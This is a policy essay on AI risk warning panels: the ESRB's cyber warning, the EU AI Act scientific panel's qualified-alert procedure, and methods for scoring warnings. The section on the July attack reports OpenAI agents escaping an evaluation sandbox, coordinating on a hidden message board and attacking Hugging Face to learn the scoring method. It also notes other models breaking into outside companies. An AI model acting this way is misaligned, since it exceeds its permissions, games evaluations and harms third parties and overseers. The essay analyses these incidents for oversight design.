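AI scientists could have improved the evidence most. Using only results that AISI had published by May, they might have written:

A new model took over a simulated company network without human help in six of ten attempts. Models from late 2025 completed about a third of the steps on average. The network had no defenders and the new model began with access to it, so we do not know how often it would succeed against a bank.

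This wording is more modest than the ESRB's text and more useful to a bank's security staff. Staff would learn from it that the model is dangerous once it is inside a weakly defended network, so they should check how easily an intruder could get in and how quickly they would notice. A sceptic would also find it harder to dismiss as repeating a company's advertising.

The ESRB could also have estimated when attackers would get similar models, but it wrote only that this would happen "eventually". Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months, which gives early August if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. The gap may be wider for hacking, as it was for mathematics, so a panel might have given a range of four to twelve months. Even from that range, banks would have seen that a plan due at the end of October could come too late. The British agency dates the rise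 in attacks to September, which fits the early end of the range, although the open models involved may have been much weaker than Mythos.

Another gap concerns who benefits from the models. The ESRB claims that people who could not previously carry out advanced attacks will now be able to. AISI had commissioned a randomised trial on nearly this question, testing whether access to AI helps less skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. It ended before Mythos Preview came out, so it could not show how much the newest models help. But a panel could have used it as a baseline and asked for a repeat with the new models, this time against a network with working defences.

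The scientists would have needed the ESRB just as much. Few of them could have explained why a delay in patching might move deposits from small banks to large ones, and none could have ordered 111 banks to produce a plan. The best arrangement would probably have been a joint text in which AI scientists took responsibility for the claims about what the models could do and when attackers might have them, and the ESRB for the claims about the effects on the financial system. Each group could then have corrected its own half. For example, if the models had done badly in tests on defended networks, the scientists could have lowered their estimate without the ESRB having to withdraw its advice on repairing software faster.

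## The EU scientific panel's qualified alert and its first months

The EU scientific panel could have supplied the evidence that the ESRB's warning lacked. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, about three weeks before the ESRB adopted the warning. If a majority of them suspect that an AI model is dangerous, they can send a formal notice, called a qualified alert, to the Commission's AI Office. The Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

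In the panel's first six months, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. There is no public record of the panel sending an alert about these cases or anything else.

### Who the members are

According to the European Commission, most of the experts work at universities, and the others come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths of them must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 of the current 60 do. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, though the Commission formally makes both appointments.

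The Commission closed applications for the panel in September 2025 and announced the members eight and a half months later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The members then had only two months to organise themselves before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

The panel's independence rules are fairly strict. A member may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. Members must publish a declaration of their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. *Article 68* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The UN panel, by contrast, includes employees of large technology companies.

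The rule on contracts covers experts but doesn't mention their employers, so it is unclear whether an employer's contracts count. METR and Apollo Research both examine unreleased models under agreements with developers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, is on the panel. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of some of its best knowledge of how companies test models. It seems better for them to declare the connection and stay out of votes about that company.

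Besides sending alerts, panel members help the AI Office develop tests, advise on which models need the strictest rules, and support national authorities on request. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but its regulation provides no pay for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Members with limited time therefore have a financial reason to do the Office's tasks first.

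### From suspicion to decision

*Article 90*, on the European Commission's website, lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. That classification would give the model's developer extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

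*Recital 113*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, describes alerts as a way to find models that the Commission did not know about but perhaps should have classified. For example, a developer with unusually efficient methods might train a powerful model using less compute than the Act's threshold. Panel members who noticed its capabilities could send an alert.

A "reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a panel that may be right to warn of a severe danger that is 5% likely. The words "concrete identifiable" raise the standard. Members would probably meet it if they could explain how a model would help attackers shut down a payment system, but probably not if they found a model's behaviour strange and could not say what harm might follow.

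Articles 18 and 19 of the European Commission's implementing regulation set out what happens next:

1. One or more members draft the alert, without needing anyone's permission. They must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert.
2. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for it.
3. The panel sends it through a secure interface, which the AI Office has to provide. The panel can use the same interface to correct or withdraw the alert later.
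4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete alert whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Before using them, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit.
5. If the Office decides not to use these powers, it closes the alert.
6. If it goes ahead, the panel's secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

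The panel does not have to state a probability, a time horizon, a requested action or grounds for withdrawal, but it can include all four because it may add any information it considers relevant.

Because an alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members take part, 69% of them must support the alert. The regulation lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This would make it easier for 60 busy people to reach decisions, but it is unclear from the regulation whether silence can count towards the 31 votes.

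If the AI Office decides to act, it can choose between measures of very different strength.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information from the developer | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code | Existing information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risks |
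| 93 | Request compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation must first raise serious concern |

The AI Office can therefore meet the two-week deadline just by deciding to write a letter to the developer, and no deadline applies to the later steps. To conduct an evaluation, the Office must also consult the Board. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Board met on 18 November and did not expect to meet again until early March. In an emergency, the Office would presumably have to consult it in writing or call an extra meeting.

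An alert on the second ground could also succeed and still be closed, so a closed alert is not necessarily a failure. The natural response is for the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk under Article 52. If the Office took no other step, it would have used none of its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and would have to close the alert.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appears not to have changed the alert procedure. The European Commission's consolidated versions of *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* mark no changes as of 27 July,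 and Article 92 still refers to alerts under Article 90. The implementing regulation, which contains the majority vote and the two-week deadline, is not among the three laws listed in the amendment's title.

### An alert about a trend

Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model", and every alert must give a developer's contact details. This works for a sudden advance in one model, but not for a faster trend across the industry. Suppose five companies' models all improve at hacking every month, and the panel thinks hospitals need to prepare. The panel could send five alerts, but in each one it would have to show that the model concerned posed a concrete risk. The AI Office could close all five on the grounds that no model was much more dangerous than its competitors.

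The panel could instead write an opinion about the trend, since Article 68 gives it a general task of advising the AI Office. The secretariat would have to publish the opinion, except for trade secrets and other confidential material, but the Office would have no deadline for answering it. A qualified alert can get a decision about a single model, though perhaps without publicity. An opinion would publicize the trend without getting a decision, which might be enough when hospitals or banks have to do most of the work of responding, because the AI Office does not supervise them.

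### Delays, reasons and publication

As with information requests, the AI Office can restart its two-week deadline as often as it likes by asking questions. If an alert arrives on 1 March, and the Office twice asks a question on the last day and waits ten days for each answer, its decision is not due until 2 May.

Some questions will be reasonable, and an official who could not ask them might close a weak alert. But the regulation could pause the clock while the panel answers, instead of restarting it. Article 19 is also carelessly drafted. It lets the Office question "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the whole panel, and it is unclear whether that member could answer for the panel or would need another vote. The Commission seems to have copied the phrase from its rules on information requests, which a single rapporteur makes.

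A more serious gap is that the regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons or report to the Board when it rejects an alert, though it must do so when it refuses the panel's request for company information. The Office must also explain its decision to a national authority when it turns down a request for the panel's help. The Act requires the Office to inform the Board of measures it takes, so member states might never hear about an alert that led to no action. The ESRB's act-or-explain rule is much stricter.

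Lawmakers apparently expected a stronger response. In Recital 163, part of the Act's introduction, they wrote of alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals help people interpret a law and do not create duties, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. The AI Office could still choose to give reasons, and it would probably find it uncomfortable to ignore 60 well-known scientists. If it did ignore them, they could not simply publish their evidence, because members have to protect confidential information and the Commission can dismiss those who do not.

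It is also unclear whether anyone must publish an alert. Article 12 of the regulation requires the secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives in its tasks under Article 68. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, which suggests that an alert should be public once the secretariat has removed anything confidential. But an alert is not obviously an opinion or a recommendation, and the regulation has separate rules for it. The AI Office could defend either reading, and it would find it easier to keep alerts secret. Nobody has a clear duty even to publish the number of alerts.

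The AI Office might help resolve that question, because it runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, including those on voting, and must agree to them. It also identifies and manages conflicts of interest. AI Office staff can therefore influence how the panel votes on alerts addressed to the Office. They have no vote, and the regulation gives them no right to stop an alert that 31 members support. The greater risk is that they delay a difficult case or steer members towards other work.

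The panel could fix some of these problems through its rules of procedure, if the secretariat agreed. For example, it could announce the date and general subject of any alert it sent. The Commission could amend its own regulation to require reasons for closing an alert and to allow only one round of questions. Extending Article 90 to industry-wide trends would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

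### The July attack

The panel had a possible case for an alert within two months. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than at stealing the answers.

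The coordination should worry a warning panel most, because testing one agent at a time would not reveal it. The motive is also concerning, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get something as minor as a scoring method.

Other companies had similar incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI's models had also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not send it the incident report the Act required.

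These incidents involved three developers in about four months, so they look more like a trend than a fault in one model. An alert about the July attack alone would have been easier to write because METR had published detailed evidence and everyone knew which company to contact.

The legal difficulty is that OpenAI's agents were in a test, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run.

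The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on a real company had real-world effects. But lawmakers were thinking of planned trials, not escapes, so the argument that the exemption doesn't apply might fail in court. It would have been safer to investigate whether OpenAI's models already on the market could behave the same way, and to base the alert on those models.

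### What the panel did in October and November

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the panel |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| By 21 September | The Commission has sent developers its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology |
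| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting, its first in person |

The first official response to the attacks was mild. Two days before the new powers took effect, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission then sent its first formal requests for information, asking how developers secured their models, allowed outside testing and monitored models already in use.

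The special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

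The panel made its clearest contribution after the special meeting by supplying questions for the information requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Asking about every case was sensible, because OpenAI had already failed to report one. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, which suggests that its advice had some effect, although the Commission has not disclosed who proposed which question.

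At the November meeting, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. The members, appointed nearly six months earlier, were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

None of the Commission's public accounts of the panel mentions a qualified alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, but it probably has not, because it is still planning its initial work.

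### Was informal influence enough?

There is a good case that the panel did not need to send an alert. The AI Office knew about the attacks and was already investigating. To send an alert after the special meeting, members would have had to draft it, find 31 votes and wait up to two weeks for a decision. The Office might well have decided to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it did anyway. By contributing questions, the members influenced the investigation without a vote. They also avoided testing their new power on a case where the law was uncertain. If the Office had closed the first alert because it concerned a model in testing, later alerts might have become harder to send.

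But this comparison counts from 9 October, more than ten weeks after the attack. If the members had begun work in August, when METR published its findings, and sent an alert on 2 September, the AI Office would have had to decide by 16 September, barring further questions. That is about four weeks before Euronews reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's panel, which cannot require anyone to make a decision, published its brief on the attack on 21 September. Informal influence was probably faster than an alert started in October would have been, but not faster than one started in August.

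An alert could also have led to an evaluation, not just a letter. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Office can do this without an alert, but an evaluation would be easier to justify if a majority of the EU's own experts had asked for one. An alert would also have left a dated record of what the panel believed. Outsiders can't tell from the questions alone whether the members thought another attack was 2% or 40% likely, or whether they wanted OpenAI to stop anything.

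The informal route was reasonable for a new panel and an AI Office that was paying attention. It would be much less useful if the Office had overlooked a danger or did not want to hear about it, which is when a formal alert matters most.

### The dispute over enforcement

The Commission maintains that it already has the powers it needs. In September a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, describes the EU's reasoning that companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel held its special meeting the same day, so she gave her public verdict before the experts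 could have studied the question properly.

Many critics accept that the powers exist but doubt that the Commission will use them quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could already test, restrict or recall dangerous models, but needed political backing, money and expertise. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that information requests alone are not enough.

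In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about themselves. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a company can tell the regulator that it has shut down the model concerned and now uses another, so restricting one model may not prevent the next incident. He suggests that regulators could limit models' internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

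The Commission has a decent reason for starting with letters. To evaluate a model for compliance, the AI Office must first find that its information is insufficient, and a company could challenge an evaluation that skipped this step. But the Office had already found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate by mid-October. If their formal answers are also inadequate, the case for an evaluation will be strong, and further rounds of questions would support the critics' view that the Office is too slow.

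The panel could prepare for such a case by writing a trial alert about the July attack, using only evidence that was public by the end of August, and asking the AI Office to handle it as if it were real. Members would learn how long it takes to find 31 votes, whether the secure interface works, and who answers the Office's questions. The Office would have to show what it does when it closes an alert, including whether it gives reasons. The exercise would be worth a few weeks of part-time work because it would reveal problems before a real emergency.

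## Judging afterwards whether a warning was right

A danger may not appear because the warning was wrong or because people acted on it, and outsiders often can't tell which. Suppose a panel sends 20 warnings and correctly estimates that each danger has a 30% chance of occurring if nobody reacts. Without any reaction, about six occur. If the people warned take precautions that cut each chance to 10%, about two occur, and the panel seems to have exaggerated the danger threefold even though its estimates were right.

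A vague warning has the opposite problem, because nothing can prove it wrong. The ESRB's *Follow-up report on vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors* (2024) describes the board's housing warnings as covering vulnerabilities that "could be a source of risk to financial stability in the medium term". Ten years without a crisis would not contradict that statement, although a crisis would confirm it.

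### House prices after 2022

The ESRB warned Sweden and Luxembourg about their housing markets in 2016, and Germany in 2019. When central banks raised interest rates in 2022 to fight inflation, prices fell sharply in all three countries.

| Country | Fall in prices from the 2022 peak | Banks' mortgage lending | Where the damage was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19% for houses and 14% for flats by December 2022 | Major banks stayed resilient | Housing construction, household spending |
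| Germany | About 13% by early 2024 | Low loss rates | Commercial property |
| Luxembourg | 16.3% by early 2024 | 1.9% of mortgages non-performing at the end of 2024 | Builders, commercial property |

The Swedish price figures come from the mortgage bank SBAB, as Gulf Times reported. The German figure follows from an estimate by the Dutch bank ING (2026) that prices in early 2026 were 8.3% below their peak and just over 5% above their low point. Older German homes lost much more value than new ones. In Luxembourg, prices of existing houses fell by 21.5%, according to Ferring and Licheron (2025) in *Le Logement en chiffres*.

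Homeowners mostly kept paying their mortgages. Luxembourg's share of non-performing mortgages was only 0.4 percentage points above the EU average, but the non-performing share of commercial property loans reached 10.8%. Bankruptcies in construction and property rose by 31% in 2024, to 263. The Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Évolution de la qualité de l'actif des banques au Luxembourg* (2025) still judged the banks resilient, partly because they had lent little to these businesses. In Sweden, housing investment fell for three years in a row, and Finance Sweden's *The mortgage market in Sweden* (2025) gives falling house prices as one of the causes.

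So the price falls came, and they hurt builders, but no banking crisis followed.

### Three explanations for the missing crisis

Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, thinks the Swedish warnings were false alarms. In *Is Swedish Household Debt Too High?* (2024), he objects that the authorities compared debt with income and ignored what households own. Swedish households' net wealth was twice their debt in 1985 and five times their debt in 2024. Among mortgage borrowers, 78% own more than 30% of their home's value outright, and no fall in Swedish home prices in the past 50 years would have wiped out that much equity.

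He also points out that since 1997 Swedish household debt has been above the ESRB's threshold for a high risk of financial crisis. A supervisor can learn almost nothing about when to act from a warning that has stayed on for 28 years, through a global financial crisis, a pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates.

Others believe that precautions averted the danger. Höynck, Roma and Schlieker (2025), in *Developments in the recent euro area house price cycle*, found that euro area homes were more overvalued in 2022 than before the 2008 crisis, yet prices fell by only 3%, compared with almost 5% in the earlier downturn. They partly credit tighter lending rules, which had helped keep household debt manageable. But they also mention strong employment, fixed-rate mortgages and a shortage of homes, which the ESRB's warnings did not cause.

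The ESRB has treated the risk as one that may still materialise. In February 2024 it left every country's overall risk rating unchanged from 2021, although German prices had just fallen by 9.6% in a year. It argued that the downturn had been too short to reduce the debts households had built up. In July 2025 the deputy head of its secretariat described the fall in prices as an "orderly correction" and told members of the European Parliament that some risks were building up again (Peltonen (2025), in *Residential real estate sector vulnerabilities*).

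The right explanation probably differs by country. Germany's main response was to make banks hold extra capital against mortgages. Banks had to comply from February 2023, when prices were already falling, and they then had few mortgage losses for the capital to absorb, so it can't explain much of the mild outcome. The financial supervisor found that the requirement had no significant effect on lending or its price (BaFin's *General administrative act ordering a systemic risk buffer* (2025)). Even if the German warning was a false alarm, it seems to have done little harm.

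Sweden's precautions came earlier and affected borrowers directly. About 83% of new borrowers now pay off some of their mortgage each year, up from 42% in 2011. The Riksbank's *Macroprudential measures safeguard the resilience of the household sector* (2024) concludes that the rules have reduced the risk. That is plausible, but the paper also says the size of the risk is difficult to quantify. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how much danger the rules averted.

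The downturn was also an incomplete test, because most people kept their jobs. The ESRB wrote in 2024 that banks would suffer sizeable mortgage losses only in a major downturn that included rising unemployment. The board can fairly say that this has not happened yet, but it would be less fair to say so indefinitely, and a warning from 2016 about the "medium term" should have expired by now. BaFin set a better example in May 2025, when it cut the extra capital requirement from 2% to 1% and published its reasons for neither keeping it at 2% nor removing it.

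Sweden may soon provide better evidence. On 1 April 2026 it abolished the stricter repayment rule for people who borrow more than 4.5 times their income (Riksdag's *New mortgage rules to reduce thresholds in the housing market*). If borrowers cope just as well in the next downturn, Svensson's case will be stronger. MNI (2025) reports that the Riksbank's governor expects borrowers to be more vulnerable.

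### The Riksbank dispute

Svensson had an earlier and fiercer argument with the Riksbank over how to respond to household debt. From 2010 the bank kept interest rates higher than inflation and unemployment alone would have justified, a policy known as "leaning against the wind". It hoped this would reduce household borrowing and make a future crisis less likely or less severe.

In *Why leaning against the wind is the wrong monetary policy for Sweden*, Svensson tested the policy with the Riksbank's own published calculations. He compared the extra unemployment it would cause over the next few years with the unemployment it would prevent later by making a crisis less likely and milder. The unemployment prevented was about 0.4% of the unemployment added, so raising unemployment by one percentage point for a year would prevent the equivalent of 0.004 points in the future.

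Svensson estimated that the policy had made unemployment about 1.2 percentage points higher than necessary. It had also pushed inflation down to around zero, two points below the target. Low inflation makes existing debts harder to repay because incomes grow more slowly while the debts stay the same. He calculated that a loan had become 5% larger in real terms than it would have been with inflation on target, so the policy may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

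Svensson's result depends on how much a higher interest rate reduces the risk of a crisis, which economists know little about. But he used the Riksbank's own estimate, so the bank was poorly placed to object to it. He asked whether the policy made sense given what the bank believed at the time. That is a fairer test than hindsight, and he could apply it without waiting to see whether a crisis came.

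The bank's governor at the time, Stefan Ingves, made a claim in 2014 that was easier to check. He said that household debt must not exceed 180% of income, or economic policy would have to deal exclusively with debt. The ratio reached almost 200% in 2021. Between April and November 2022, the Riksbank raised its main rate from zero to 2.5% to fight inflation, so economic policy was clearly not dealing exclusively with debt. We can tell that Ingves was wrong on this point only because he gave a number.

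A reviewer should judge the warning and the response separately. Household debt could have been a real danger even if higher interest rates were a bad remedy. An expert panel could likewise be right about an AI model's abilities and still recommend a delay that does more harm than it prevents.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known disputed warning in AI is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published only a small version at first. It called this decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Many news reports reduced this to a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

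OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent computer science graduates had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate dangers, perhaps to advertise their products. Defenders reply that OpenAI was trying out a cautious way of publishing before it was badly needed, and that the nine-month delay did little harm. They can also argue that the fears came true later, since people have used more capable models for spam, fake news sites and impersonation.

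OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably didn't prevent a disaster. If it had, the harm should have appeared once anyone could download the model, but no major wave of abuse traced to GPT-2 followed. OpenAI seems to have been roughly right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about how soon a model would be good enough to make them common.

The argument has lasted partly because OpenAI gave no probability or date. Suppose it had announced a 10% chance that somebody would run a large disinformation campaign with GPT-2 by the end of 2020. When no such campaign came to light, sceptics could have called the estimate too high, but could not have claimed that OpenAI had predicted a catastrophe.

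### Whether false alarms reduce trust

People who worry about false alarms assume that each one makes the public less likely to respond to the next warning. The best evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested the idea in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using data on tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated whether tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado), other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

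The results were similar whether the ratio was calculated over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods. Places with many false alarms may still differ in some unmeasured way.

Survey results are more mixed. Researchers who questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown. Residents' impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Another team also found that people did not know their county's false-alarm ratio, but that they responded less to warnings in counties where it was higher.

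Deaths are better evidence than what people tell an interviewer, so the effect is probably real. But that doesn't mean forecasters should warn less. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting shorter notice to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

An AI panel would send a few warnings a year to officials, who can read its reasons, whereas families warned of a tornado have minutes to decide. Officials may be more forgiving of a false alarm if the panel told them at the start that the danger was only 10% likely. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI warnings, so a panel should count some loss of trust as a harm of each false alarm.

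### Keeping score

The Brier score is a simple way to grade probabilities. For each forecast, the panel takes the difference between the probability it gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. It then squares each difference and averages the squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a panel issues ten warnings and three come true.

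| Probability given | From the three that came true | From the seven that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 10% for all ten | 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 60% for the three, 10% for the seven | 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 0.055 |
| "Possible" for all ten | – | – | Cannot be calculated |

The panel that gave 30% did better than the one that gave 10%, because the actual rate was three in ten. The third panel did much better still, because it could tell which dangers were more serious. If a panel only ever wrote "possible", neither it nor anyone else would learn anything from its record.

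The score works poorly for rare events. If a panel issues 20 warnings at 5% and one comes true, it scores 0.0475. If it had given 1% each time, it would have scored 0.0491, which is almost the same even though its probabilities were five times too low. There is also a 36% chance that none of 20 independent dangers at 5% happens, so an honest panel could easily look as if it keeps raising false alarms. It would need to build a record on more common events too.

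Precautions complicate scoring, but a panel can plan for them. The invented warning to the health minister put the chance of serious hospital closures at 15% if hospitals took no new precautions. The panel could add a second estimate, say 8%, if every hospital made offline copies of its records. At the end of 2027, it would score only the estimate whose condition had been met.

The panel could also forecast the steps that lead to the harm, especially those the precautions don't affect. For example, it might give a 60% chance that by June 2027 anyone can download a model that breaks into half of the simulated hospital networks. Precautions such as offline copies would not change that, so the forecast would test the panel's judgement even if the minister did everything it asked. If the ESRB had made forecasts like this for housing, it might have been right about falling prices and wrong about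 mortgage losses. That would have been much more informative than an argument about whether the whole warning was a false alarm.

### A routine for reviewing warnings

A panel should decide how it will review a warning before it sends it. The routine could have four parts:

1. The panel records a dated forecast for each warning, with its probability, its deadline and the source that will settle whether the event happened. It keeps the original even if it later changes its mind.
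2. Every three months it checks the conditions it set for withdrawing the warning. If they are met, it withdraws the warning within two weeks. If the deadline passes, the warning lapses unless the panel votes to renew it with a new forecast.
3. Within 30 days of a forecast being settled or an important error coming to light, the panel publishes a correction or a result. It tells addressees which precautions they can now stop.
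4. Every three years, outsiders audit the whole record, including confidential warnings.

Revisions need not be embarrassing. In November 2022 the Riksbank forecast that Swedish home prices would fall 19.9% from their peak by late 2023, instead of the 18% it had forecast before (Bloomberg's *Riksbank Sees Deeper Home Price Fall in Sweden as Rates Rise* (2022)). Anyone with a price index could check both numbers later. A correction from an AI panel could be as short as this invented one:

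"In December we gave a 15% chance that AI-enabled attacks would close three or more emergency departments by the end of 2027. We now put it at 4%. The model did much worse against networks with active defenders than we had assumed. Hospitals should keep their offline copies, but they no longer need monthly drills."

The auditors should not be current or former panel members, and they should not work for an addressee or an AI company. The ESRB's 2024 reviewers were mostly insiders, and they tended to credit the board's warnings with changes that might have happened anyway. The IMF's evaluation office, which is independent of the IMF's management, was more willing to criticise. Auditors should look at the warnings the panel sent, the warnings it considered and dropped, and the harmful events it missed.

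Auditors can also compare organisations that followed a warning with those that ignored it, since there are usually some of each. Suppose a warning advised hospitals to keep offline copies of their records, and attackers then lock the records of 40 hospitals. If those with offline copies reopen in a day while the others take three weeks, the auditors have good evidence that the precaution worked. Hospitals that follow advice may be better run in other ways, so the comparison should account for their size and earlier security record. It is still far better than guessing what would have happened without the warning.

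### Whether scoring makes a panel timid

Panel members who know that auditors will grade them may prefer to say nothing. Weather forecasters face a similar pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how issuing fewer false alarms can mean missing more tornadoes.

Panel members can expect a worse Brier score if they understate a danger. A member who believes a danger is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for writing 30% and 0.25, which is worse, for writing 10%. But a panel can avoid bad scores by making no forecasts, so it should have to answer a fixed list of questions every quarter, whether or not it plans to issue a warning. An outside body could choose some of the questions so that the panel can't fill the list with easy ones.

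The Brier score also does not reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it cannot show whether the panel warned often enough. To judge that, auditors should add up the harm from misses and false alarms, using the ratio that lawmakers set in advance.

Members would probably still be somewhat timid about issuing warnings, since journalists will remember a spectacular false alarm better than a Brier score. The panel could publish only its combined results and give members their own scores in private. Members could then learn from their mistakes without worrying that one bad forecast would hurt their reputations at their universities.
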